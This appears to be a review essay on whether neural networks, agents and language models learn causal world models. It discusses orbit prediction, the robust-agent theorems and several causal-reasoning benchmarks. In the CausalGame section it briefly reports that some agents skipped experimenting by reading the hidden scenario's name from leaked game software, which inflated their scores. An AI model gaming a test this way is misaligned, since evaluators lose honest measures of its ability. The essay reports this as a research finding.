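The network that resembled Kepler also made the better predictions, because it could average out errors over a hundred positions instead of two. This poses a difficulty for Sutskever's argument that a good enough predictor has to understand the reality behind its data. Here, a designer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen the network with the long memory, which represents the force less well.

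### How far the repair goes

Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving every orbit the same sun, with GM fixed at 1. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varies, so two positions aren't enough to determine how strongly the star pulls, and therefore where the next position will be. A third position would in principle be enough, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether a network would use it.

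The fixed mass also limits what the "Newtonian" network can be said to know. The network has no input for the sun's mass, which never varied in its training data, so if the sun lost half its mass, the network would still make predictions based on the original mass.

The R² of 0.999 is also weaker evidence for a force inside the network than it appears. Rearranging the equation above gives the force, up to a constant factor, as r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt), which is a weighted sum of the network's output and its two inputs. For orbits that don't bend much in one time step, a linear probe might therefore find the force in any network that predicts well and keeps both inputs available. A force found this way would not clearly count as emergent by the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

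Liu and colleagues could have answered this objection by editing the force in the activations and checking whether the planet's predicted path changed, but they only probed the activations. Their explanation of the original failure is plausible, but they didn't repeat the inductive bias probe or the fine-tuning on forces, so we don't know whether their network would pass the tests that the original one failed.

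### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis offers a general account of such mixed results. It holds that deep networks understand in a fragmented way, typically relying on a patchwork of rules that each work in one region rather than on a few principles that work everywhere. A large network can fit its data as well with a patchwork as with a general rule. Training improves the network in small steps, so the network often reaches a patchwork first. Once the error is low, training puts little pressure on the network to replace the patchwork with anything more unified.

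Freeborn doesn't claim that this always happens. In one experiment, Freeborn trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. The training set contained 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got these right but failed on the others for a long time, before its accuracy on them rose sharply to nearly 100%. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours simpler solutions, and Freeborn cites earlier work in which networks without this penalty only memorised their training data.

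The Othello network provides some support for the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues found that, towards the end of a game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. It therefore seems to have a shortcut for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves anyway. But editing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it apparently uses both the shortcut and the board.

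The orbit study by Vafa and colleagues found a gap between two tasks, predicting positions and predicting forces. The network predicted orbits accurately across all kinds of solar systems, but none of the five force formulas, drawn from five samples, was right anywhere. The formulas are therefore not fragments in Freeborn's sense, which are supposed to be reliable in their own regions. The gap agrees with Freeborn's more general point that training rewards whatever helps with the training task, but it is not evidence of a patchwork within either task.

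The results of Liu and colleagues count against the hypothesis as an explanation of the orbit failure. Their long-memory network had no special pressure towards simplicity, yet it represented each orbit by the few numbers that define an ellipse. That description is compact and unified rather than a patchwork, but it covers only the path, not what would change it. A network can therefore fall short of causal understanding without being fragmented.

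They also help to answer Freeborn's open question of whether a more powerful network could find an orbit with less help. Freeborn had trained two versions of a network on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned the planet's direction in the sky as a function of the date. It reproduced the observations but gave no orbit. The other had the geometry of elliptical orbits built in and only had to find the right ellipse. It found an eccentricity of 0.096 (the modern value is 0.093) and a period of 687 days. A more powerful network can manage with less help, at least on simulated orbits, if it receives the positions as numbers rather than as 7,000 unrelated tokens.

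## The theorem that an agent robust to change must have learned a causal model

The network that predicted orbits best did not represent the gravitational force best, so accurate prediction in fixed conditions doesn't guarantee a causal model. Success in changing conditions may guarantee one. An agent is any system that makes decisions to achieve a goal. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent's decisions remain near-optimal after every change in a very large set, they contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph behind the agent's task, along with its probabilities. The proof makes no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training.

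An older result, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, shows very little about what a controller has learned, because a controller that does the same thing in every state can satisfy it. People nevertheless often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system.

### What one answer reveals

In slides for a 2024 conference talk, Richens and Everitt give the example of a medical assistant trained on records of symptoms, treatments and diseases. People often take painkillers when they feel ill, so painkillers are a sign of disease. But one user takes them because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. If the assistant still treats the painkillers as a sign of disease, it may give this user bad advice.

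In a simpler version with invented numbers, the assistant sees only whether a person takes painkillers and has to guess whether that person has an infection. In the records, 30% of people have an infection. Of these, 80% take painkillers, compared with 10% of everybody else. So 77% of people who take painkillers have an infection, and "infected" is the best guess for them.

The records fit a graph with an arrow from infection to painkillers, but they fit the reverse arrow equally well. Now suppose doctors give painkillers to everybody, and the assistant has this information.

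- If infection causes people to take painkillers, the painkillers no longer reveal anything about infection. Only 30% of people are infected, so the best guess is "not infected".
- If painkillers caused infection, they would still predict it. Now 77% of all people would be infected, and the best guess would be "infected".

An agent that guesses optimally after the change must answer differently in these two cases, so its answer shows which way the arrow points. A hidden common cause would lead to the same answer as the first graph. Richens and Everitt therefore assume that the list of variables includes every common cause, although the agent need not observe them all.

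### From answers to probabilities

One answer shows only whether a probability is above or below one half. To find its value, Richens and Everitt use mixtures of changes. Suppose that, with probability q, doctors only give everybody painkillers, and otherwise they also infect everybody. Let p be the share of people who are infected when the doctors only give painkillers. The overall probability of infection is then

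pq + (1 − q).

The best guess switches from "infected" to "not infected" when this falls below 1/2, at q = 1/(2(1 − p)). If p is 0.3, the guess switches at q = 5/7, or about 0.71. Someone who doesn't know p can try many values of q, note where the agent's guess switches, and solve for p.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its regret is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible score. If its guesses are right up to 2 percentage points less often than the best guesses, it may switch slightly too early or too late, and the estimate of p will lie between 0.286 and 0.314. If the regret is up to 4 points, the range is 0.271 to 0.327. Doubling the regret roughly doubles the possible error, and Richens and Everitt prove that this growth is linear when the regret is small. The reconstructed graph may also lack some arrows, because an effect smaller than the error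 can't be distinguished from no effect.

With more variables, the reconstruction works backwards from the agent's score. It first finds the probabilities for the score's direct causes, then uses them to find the probabilities for the causes of those causes, and so on. It may fail in exceptional cases, such as a variable that affects how much the score varies but not its average, because changing that variable never changes the best decision. As in the causal hierarchy theorem, the exceptions have measure zero.

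Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction method on 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They showed that they could recover the causal model from decisions alone, and measured how errors in the graph and the probabilities depended on regret. The simulations don't show that any AI system in use is robust enough for the method to work on it.

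### What the agent has to withstand

The theorem has three demanding conditions:

- **The decision doesn't affect the outcome through the environment.** Guessing that somebody has an infection doesn't change whether they have one. Choosing a treatment does, so the 2024 theorem doesn't cover treatment.
- **The agent knows what has changed.** In the example, it knows that doctors have given everybody painkillers.
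- **The set of changes is very large.** For a yes-or-no variable, somebody can leave it alone, swap its values, force it to "yes" or force it to "no". Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, and the agent must also handle every mixture of them.

Whoever reconstructs the model must also know which variables matter and how the agent's score depends on them.

Richens and Everitt argue that the second condition makes their result stronger, because an agent that can cope without being told about a change could ignore the information. But an agent can cope with some changes only if somebody reports them. For example, an assistant that sees only that a person takes painkillers can't tell whether a doctor prescribed them.

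The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce a robust agent. If the training data fit both directions of the arrow, they don't determine which guess is right after the change. A network's inductive bias might still lead it to the correct direction, and its choices would then reveal the correct graph. The theorem supports part of Pearl's case, since an agent without the causal information can't be robust to all these changes. But it also supports his opponents, because a robust network would have acquired that information, however its developers trained it.

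The theorem is also consistent with Nastl and Hardt's finding that models with all features predicted better than models restricted to causes, because an agent with a causal model can still use inputs that aren't causes. For example, the medical assistant should use painkiller use as an input, even though it is an effect of infection, as long as people take painkillers for the usual reasons.

### Agents that act on the world

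In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed the first condition. Their theorem covers, for example, a factory robot that moves around, uses tools and transforms products. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent's choices reveal the full causal model, which can then be used to work out the best choices for other agents in the same setting. However, the method in their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), requires a perfectly optimal agent and doesn't recover the causes of variables that the agent's decision directly affects.

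Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that face new goals in unchanging conditions. The world has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, or choices between such sequences. Suppose that, for every goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then its choices determine the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

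√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps, and at most 0.007 for goals of up to 10,001 steps.

A robot pushing a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes illustrates how the proof works. The robot presses a red or blue button, then pushes the door 100 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A robot that plans well will press blue if k is 29 or less and red if k is 30 or more. From the value of k at which it changes buttons, we can infer that the door opens on about 30% of pushes.

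Agents that consider only the next step are an exception. Their choices show which action is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. Such an agent would pick the same door whether the two doors open on 90% and 80% of pushes or on 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that even optimal choices put no useful limits on any of the probabilities for these agents. The medical assistant also makes single decisions, but mixing changes in known proportions provides a scale for measuring probabilities, as a long series of pushes does for the robot.

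Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. But as the agents learned to handle longer goals well on average, the average error in the reconstructed model still fell in proportion to 1/√n.

An agent with a single goal would need far less knowledge. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for maximising a reward contains only as many bits of information about the world as the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to specify 2,000 transition probabilities with any precision.

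### New goals and new conditions

Achieving new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new conditions does. Suppose an agent's world includes air pressure and a barometer needle, which always change together. If none of the agent's actions can move one without the other, it can plan perfectly without knowing which causes which. It needs to know that only if somebody holds the needle still. Richens and colleagues conclude that their theorem guarantees a model of what the agent's own actions do, but not of how the variables affect one another at a given moment.

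*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that neither kind of success guarantees knowledge of counterfactuals. Even an agent that knew exactly what every action does could not, in general, work out from that alone what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Nayebi also relaxes the conditions of the 2025 theorem. The agent has to do well only on average over a set of test goals, and it may choose its actions partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also allows random choices and worlds that the agent sees only in part, and shows that much simpler goals are enough. The conclusion therefore still holds for agents that randomise, although the model recovered from their choices is less accurate.

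Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, drop the assumption that somebody tells the agent what has changed. For example, a robot might reach a junction where the left corridor is blocked on some days and the right one on others. If the junction looks the same every day, the robot must remember something that indicates which corridor is blocked. Yamin and colleagues prove that any agent that does well in both conditions must reach such a point with different memories in each.

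### Whether the agent has the model

Richens and Everitt draw a philosophical conclusion from their theorem: "There is no robust control without 'understanding'". They use "understanding" to mean having learned a causal model of the system.

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects to the term "world model". On its account, an agent has a world model only if part of its internal structure represents the world and the agent consults that part. The theorem is only about behaviour. It shows that an outside algorithm can build a model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses one. The post compares this to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in economics. If a person's choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms, an economist can construct a utility function that those choices maximise, but the person need not have any such function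 in mind.

If a lookup table listed the best decision after each change, anyone could reconstruct the causal graph from it, just as they could from a robust agent. Yet no part of the table would represent an arrow from infection to painkillers.

Pearl's objection to such tables, that they would soon be too big to store, applies here too. It is a good reason to expect that the agent contains some of the world's causal structure, but it isn't part of the proof, and a compact program need not have a separate part for each cause.

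The comparison with economics also understates what the theorems show. Richens and colleagues point out that we might use a theorem of the economists' kind to assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, and nothing guarantees that those beliefs are true. Their own method recovers how the world actually works, which is possible only if the agent's choices carry that information. But something can carry information without understanding it, as tree rings do with past rainfall. Richens and colleagues write that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what it knows.

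The work on memory partly closes the gap. In Yamin and colleagues' setting, only the agent's memory can lead it to act differently at the same junction, so the agent both stores and uses the distinction between the two kinds of day. But that distinction is much less than a causal model. To show that somebody could decode the effects of actions from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory is good enough to predict the agent's prospects on a rich set of extra test goals. Even then, the agent may not use that information.

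How serious the objection is depends on what understanding requires. An agent that chooses well after every intervention comes close to meeting Woodward's condition, because its choices imply what each intervention would do. Strevens also requires a grasp of the explanation, and the theorem gives no evidence that the agent has one. Freeborn requires the model to be part of the system, so he would have to decide whether the system includes the algorithm that reconstructs the graph. That algorithm contributes a lot to the reconstruction, since it queries the agent a great many times and takes the agent's goal as an input.

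### Agents that withstand fewer changes

Even if the theorem established understanding, it might not apply to any existing system. The pneumonia network's predictions got worse when the link between hospital and disease changed, and the protein networks' predictions mostly stayed the same when a binding site was blocked. We therefore can't infer from their robustness that such networks have a causal model, though the theorem doesn't show that they lack one. An agent may also have a good model but plan badly with it.

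Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes will still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. This is plausible, since their theorem allows accuracy to fall gradually as regret grows, but they don't prove it for smaller sets of changes.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, develop a more local guarantee for agents with varied goals. They first prove that an imperfect agent whose choices are deterministic and depend only on its goal and current state will fail badly at some sufficiently long goal, so no such agent can meet the 2025 theorem's condition for goals of every length. They instead test the agent on goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition, such as whether pushing the door opens it. If the agent does well on these goals, we can accurately estimate that transition's probability from its choices.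 A model built from the agent's behaviour can still be wrong about other transitions, so a system might deserve trust about doors even if we can't learn anything reliable about stairs from its behaviour.

A further difficulty is that Richens and Everitt's method starts from a list of variables, whereas many networks receive only raw data such as pixels. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) distinguish between a predictor, which specifies what is likely to happen next; a representation, which turns observations into usable variables; and a causal model, which supports interventions. They note that researchers studying agents still mostly treat a world model as a table of transitions, and that raw data usually determine the variables only up to certain changes, such as swapping the labels of two blocks.

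Richens and Everitt hope that people will be able to extract causal models from capable systems and learn from them. They mention AlphaFold, which, according to a 2022 study, has not improved scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. But a reconstructed model is trustworthy only if the agent's regret is known to be small after each change. To check this, scientists need to know the best decisions, either from experiments or from a causal model they already have. Extraction would save them work if an agent's success on the changes they had tested were good evidence of its success on the rest, but the theorem assumes the agent succeeds on all of them and gives no way to infer this from tests on some.

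## How language models handle causal questions

Researchers can put causal questions to a language model in plain words, so they don't have to reconstruct its causal knowledge from thousands of choices. But a correct answer can come from at least three different abilities:

- recalling a causal fact that somebody has written down
- inferring a causal conclusion from premises or data in the question
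- finding an unknown cause by experiment

A model can be good at one of these and bad at another, so each needs its own tests.

### Recalling causal facts

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes the other. Statistical methods for this task use measurements of both variables, but GPT-4 was right 97% of the time from the names alone, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method. Kıcıman and colleagues suggested that language models could supply background knowledge that statisticians usually have to get from experts, though they warned that the models also failed in unpredictable ways.

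In the same year, Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots". Like Pearl, they argued that these models can repeat what people have written about causes without having a causal model of their own. On this view, GPT-4 gets altitude and temperature right because many people have written that mountains are cold, and it would have no way to answer if nobody had ever discussed the two variables.

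Both groups could be right about this experiment. GPT-4 saw no measurements, so its answers must have come from its training, which is also why it might replace an expert. Recall isn't a defect in itself, since people learn most causal facts from others too. But calling the models parrots also implies that they can only recall, and testing that requires questions whose answers nobody has written down.

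### Inferring the answer from a causal graph

In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a program that generates causal questions. Each problem describes a causal graph in words, gives some probabilities and ends with a yes-or-no question from one of Pearl's three levels. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each problem contains everything a model needs to answer it.

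One such question concerns a hypothetical drug that affects how well patients sleep. Both the drug and sleep affect recovery, and no other factors are involved. Does the drug raise the chance of recovery through its effect on sleep?

| | Sleep well | Recover if they sleep well | Recover if they sleep badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| With the drug | 70% | 30% | 10% |

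Overall, the recovery rate falls from 32% without the drug (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2) to 24% with it (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1). But the question is about patients who don't take the drug but sleep as they would have slept with it. Their chance of recovery is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 41%, above the original 32%, so the answer is yes. A model that compared only recovery with and without the drug would answer no.

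According to figures reprinted in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-3.5 answered 52.2% of CLadder's questions correctly in 2023, hardly better than guessing, and GPT-4 answered 62.0%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and tested later models on them. GPT-5.5 got 94.7% right when it could reason at length before answering, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.5%. GPT-5.5 did just as well (95.2%) on questions whose causal relations contradict common sense, so it can't simply be recalling facts about the world.

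Clarke and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the models reason causally. CLadder has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained models on its questions, and the program that generates the questions leaves patterns in them. For example, in many questions about a treatment's average effect, comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer, whatever the causal graph. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple method that combines the answers of many decision trees, on superficial features such as those two numbers and whether the word "increase" appears. It got 86.8% right, even though it can't represent a causal graph.

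| | All questions | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 81.4% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% |

The details don't fit the suspicion very well. Collider bias arises when two variables affect a third. If talent and good looks both help actors become famous, the two may be correlated among famous actors although neither affects the other. In CLadder, the answer to whether one affects the other is always no, so a model only has to notice whether the question says "affect" or "not affect". If GPT-5.6 Sol had learned the program's patterns, these questions should have been among the easiest for it. The forest did no better than guessing on deterministic counterfactuals, which resemble Pearl's firing squad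 puzzle, so its patterns can't explain why both models got about 94% of them right. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points, which is surprising if the model was only matching surface patterns.

In another test, Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of the graph, the background conditions or both. The accuracy of five models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. This does not necessarily count against the models, because a statistician could also answer the question about the drug without the description, by inferring the graph from which probabilities are given. When the researchers deleted probabilities instead, the models still did 11 to 21 points better than guessing. Some of those answers may also be legitimate, since a graph with no path from one variable to another shows that the first has no effect on the second.

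Two other findings are harder to explain away. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong. On CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactual reasoning, every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. Oddly, though, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did no better than GPT-3.5. Faulty questions or a faulty answer key could also produce these scores, so somebody should check a sample by hand before relying on them.

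CLadder therefore shows that models have become much better at questions of this form, but it does not show how much of the improvement would carry over to other forms.

### Inferring a graph from correlations

A second test by Jin and colleagues, Corr2Cause, gives the model no graph. The question lists which variables are correlated, and the model has to decide whether a causal claim follows. For example, there might be only three variables, A, B and C, with no hidden causes. A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and the model has to decide whether A affects C.

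Suppose that A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. It follows that A affects C. If C affected both A and B, or lay between them in a chain, A and B would normally be correlated, so the only graph left has arrows from A and B to C. Now suppose instead that A and B are correlated, but not among cases with the same value of C. It no longer follows that A affects C. A might affect C, which affects B, but the chain could equally run the other way, or C could affect both. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) describes how the benchmark gets its answers from an algorithm that works out which arrows such facts determine.

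When Jin and colleagues introduced the Corr2Cause benchmark in 2023, they tested 17 language models, which did little better than guessing. Further training on the benchmark raises scores a lot, but *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes that models trained this way fail when the variables are renamed. Renaming doesn't change what follows from what, so this failure suggests that the models are repeating patterns rather than reasoning. Akiba similarly found that a model chose worse causal structures when codes replaced the variable names. More recent work tries to get better answers by using models that reason at length, or by having a model write a summary of the graph before it answers.

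### Training on simulated causal systems

Good training material for causal reasoning is scarce because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, May 2026) addresses this by having language models write structural causal models as Python programs. Running the programs gives the correct answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

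The language model writes the program one variable at a time, up to ten, with a check at each step, because it makes more mistakes when it writes a large program all at once. Most of the variables have meaningless four-letter names, so recall doesn't help.

Astorga and colleagues used these programs to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. The model attempted questions about systems with two variables, and they trained it further on its correct attempts. They then repeated this with four, six and eight variables. With the same number of questions, increasing the number of variables gradually worked better than training only on the smallest systems or only on the largest.

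On new systems with meaningless names, the model's accuracy rose from 14.7% to 39.2%, not far below GPT-5.5's 44.7%. The scores are low partly because a model has to predict every variable in the system correctly. If it had an independent 92% chance of getting each of ten values right, it would get all ten right only 43% of the time.

The training partly carried over to other systems. With medical variables, the small model improved from 18.3% to 31.1%, compared with 60.9% for GPT-5.5. Qwen3-4B, a newer and slightly larger model, scored 39.6% without this training. Training on programs also helped the small model with systems described in ordinary English, more than training on English descriptions alone did.

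These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training answers include interventions and counterfactuals and every question comes with the full causal model. The study shows that training on examples can make a network better at calculating what follows from a causal model. It doesn't test whether a network can find the causal model itself.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

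Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed in 2023 that a network can learn how to look for causes without doing any experiments during training. Their networks learned only by imitating recordings of an expert, who first intervened on the variables in a simulated system and then used the results to reach a goal.

An example shows why this can work. In a set of recordings, an expert opens boxes that each have four levers, trying the levers one by one until the box opens and then using the same lever again. The fourth lever never works. A network trained on these recordings might learn only which levers open boxes, in which case it will ignore the fourth. If it learns the expert's procedure instead, it will try the levers one by one on a new box, and so can discover that the fourth one works there.

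Lampinen and colleagues found that their networks had learned something like a procedure for finding causal links. In new systems, the networks identified and used links that had never occurred in their training recordings. A language model trained only to predict text could do something similar after reading a few examples of experiments with explanations.

This weakens the critics' reply that a network's data can teach it only about interventions someone has already made. That may be true of particular effects, but the data can also teach the network a method for finding new ones. The method helps only if, after training, the network can act on the system it is studying, which a chatbot without access to that system can't do. Text contains many descriptions of experiments that language models can imitate. Several studies from 2026 tested how well the models actually experiment on unfamiliar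 systems.

### The drones that came back

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which an agent must design a drone that survives its missions. The game has 14 versions, each with a hidden structural causal model that determines which drones survive. The agent divides protection among seven components, such as the engine and the antenna. It can test 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, which the game tests on 1,000 drones. The agent must also explain the design in a short report.

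Some versions hide a common cause, and others add noise to the measurements. In the "antenna trap", the agent sees damage only on drones that return. Bad weather breaks antennas, but a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the drones lose their antennas. 80% of those drones survive, but only 40% of the drones with working antennas do. Out of 100 drones, 40 return with a broken antenna and 20 with a working one. Two thirds of the survivors have broken antennas, so an agent might decide to protect the antenna better. Survival would fall from 60% to 44% if 90% of antennas then withstood the weather, and rise to 76% if only 10% did.

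Chen and colleagues tested 30 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7 Max, but not the GPT-6 models or the newer Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average survival rate of 68.0%. The best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%, depending on the version, and random designs achieve 52%.

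More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5, which scored 66.8% at its ordinary reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest, a difference well within the noise. When the agents saw a balanced sample of drones instead of only the survivors, their average rose from 63.8% to 72.5%, so the filtered evidence had misled them.

The reports were worse than the designs. Other language models graded the reports and gave only 5–7% of sessions credit for causal reasoning, although 8–13% scored above zero on the individual criteria. The graders agreed only moderately about these criteria. Still, among designs that did well in the trials (75% to 85% survival), those with a sound causal explanation did 3 points better in the final test than in the trials, while the others did 4.5 points worse.

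The gap between 68% and the best possible rate partly reflects the difficulty of the task. Chen and colleagues found the best designs using equations that were hidden from the agents. If an agent tests 20 drones with a true survival rate of 70%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 10 points, so a single batch can't reliably distinguish a 68% design from an 80% one. A good statistician with the same 200 drones would be a fairer benchmark, but the study's simple baselines include nothing comparable.

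Some failures had causes other than bad luck with small batches. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reduced the antenna's protection to a good level and saw 70% of the drones survive, but then submitted a design with twice as much protection. Some agents also found ways to avoid experimenting. Before the researchers fixed a leak, agents could read the name of the hidden scenario from the game's software, and survival averaged 18.5 points higher in sessions where they did.

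### Repairing a broken system

*ACED*, by a different group (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models in October and compared them with ordinary statistical procedures. In each task, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find a remedy. In each experiment, it can set any of about 25 controls and observe 400 units, so chance matters much less than in the drone game. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, which makes background knowledge unreliable.

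GPT-6 Astra found a remedy that achieved at least 90% of the possible improvement in about 53% of the tasks, and in 43% it also explained the cause adequately. GPT-6.1 Sol did both in 32% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%.

In some of the tasks, one control changes the reported output but not the real output, just as pushing a barometer's needle changes the reading but not the air pressure. GPT-6 Astra repaired 78% of these systems, so it usually avoided mistaking a change in the reported output for a change in the real one. But when two independent causes each caused part of the loss, it succeeded only 6% of the time, and neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor Claude Opus 5.5 did better.

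In about nine tenths of the tasks, the two GPT-6 models tested the relevant controls in the direction that helps, but they ever tried a combination and dose that worked in only about half. Poor record-keeping was part of the problem. An agent normally sees only its latest result and its own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the whole history, its success rate at both finding and explaining a remedy rose from 41% to 56%.

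A short script did almost as well as the best agent at finding remedies. It measured the system once, ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, tested them in that order, and found a working remedy in 51% of the tasks. Since correlations and a series of experiments are often enough to find a remedy, finding one is weak evidence of causal understanding. The script was poor at identifying the mechanism, so an agent's explanation of the mechanism is a better test of whether it has worked out the cause.

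The study also shows why inference and discovery need separate tests. In a second set of tasks, the question specified which effect or decision mattered, so the agent only had to gather and interpret the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro got up to 90% right on these tasks, among the best results of the 17 models tested, although it could hardly repair anything.

### Games without instructions

The results on ARC-AGI-3 seem to contradict this picture. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games on a coloured grid that come without instructions, so an agent has to act to find out what its actions do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation reported at its launch in March 2026 that people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures in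 Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% with the standard setup.

The results differ partly because Chen, Chen and colleagues tested older models on the drones, but the tasks also differ. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent sees how the grid changes after each action. It has no old records that could mislead it, and it doesn't have to estimate a survival rate from a few drones. The rise is strong evidence that agents can now work out unknown rules by acting, as Pearl's baby does with the toys in its crib, but it is little help in judging whether they would notice that they can inspect only the drones that came back.

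CausalGame tests this, but a low score may also come from noise, poor search or bad notes. The repair tasks provide a little more evidence, since GPT-6 Astra fixed 56% of the systems in which a selection process had filtered the records.

### Children as experimenters

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long argued that children learn much as scientists do. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, her July 2026 piece in The Humanist Review, contrasts this with AI through stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. She had told the Templeton Foundation that the golem, an artificial being that escapes its maker's control, is the wrong image for current systems. In the folk tale of stone soup, travellers promise to make soup from a stone, but the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. This fits Gopnik's view of AI as a cultural technology, which passes on what people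 have already found out.

Her best-known evidence is an experiment with a virtual machine and coloured blocks, and Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes her account of it. Four-year-olds tried things out and found the right answer after a few attempts. GPT-3 and other language models received a written description of the events the children had seen, and GPT-3 "bombed".

The comparison wasn't equal, because the children could experiment and the models could only read. The models are also now several generations old. A later study, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026), let adults and models choose their own tests on a similar machine. Sometimes any one of several objects could set the machine off, and sometimes it took two or more together. Adults have usually found combinations harder to identify when they could only watch. Choosing their own tests helped them a great deal, but they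 still needed more tests to identify a combination than to identify objects that worked alone.

Some of the language models were nearly as accurate as the adults, and like the adults, they did worse on combinations. But they often explored less efficiently. So the ability to find a simple unknown cause no longer clearly separates language models from people, although people may still need fewer experiments.

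## Learning features and variables that stay valid across environments

An agent can find causes by changing one part of a system and watching the rest. A learner that can't experiment may still have data from several environments, where nature or other people have made the changes. Such data can help the learner find causes, because a causal mechanism usually keeps working the same way when other parts of the system change.

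For example, each kilometre of height lowers the temperature by about 6 °C in both Austria and the Netherlands, although Austria has far more high ground. The relation for predicting height from temperature differs between the two countries, because a reading of 0 °C suggests a mountain station in Austria but only a cold day in the Netherlands.

### Relations that don't change

In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a statistical method called invariant causal prediction. It assumes that the environments differ because of interventions that do not change how the outcome responds to its direct causes. The method searches for a set of variables whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment.

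Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the idea with a cause X₁, an outcome Y and an effect X₂:

- X₁ is random, with variance σ².
- Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ².
- X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1.

The best linear rule for predicting Y multiplies each available variable by a coefficient. Here are the coefficients in two environments:

| Variables used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
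|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 1 | 1 |
| Effect only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Cause and effect | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

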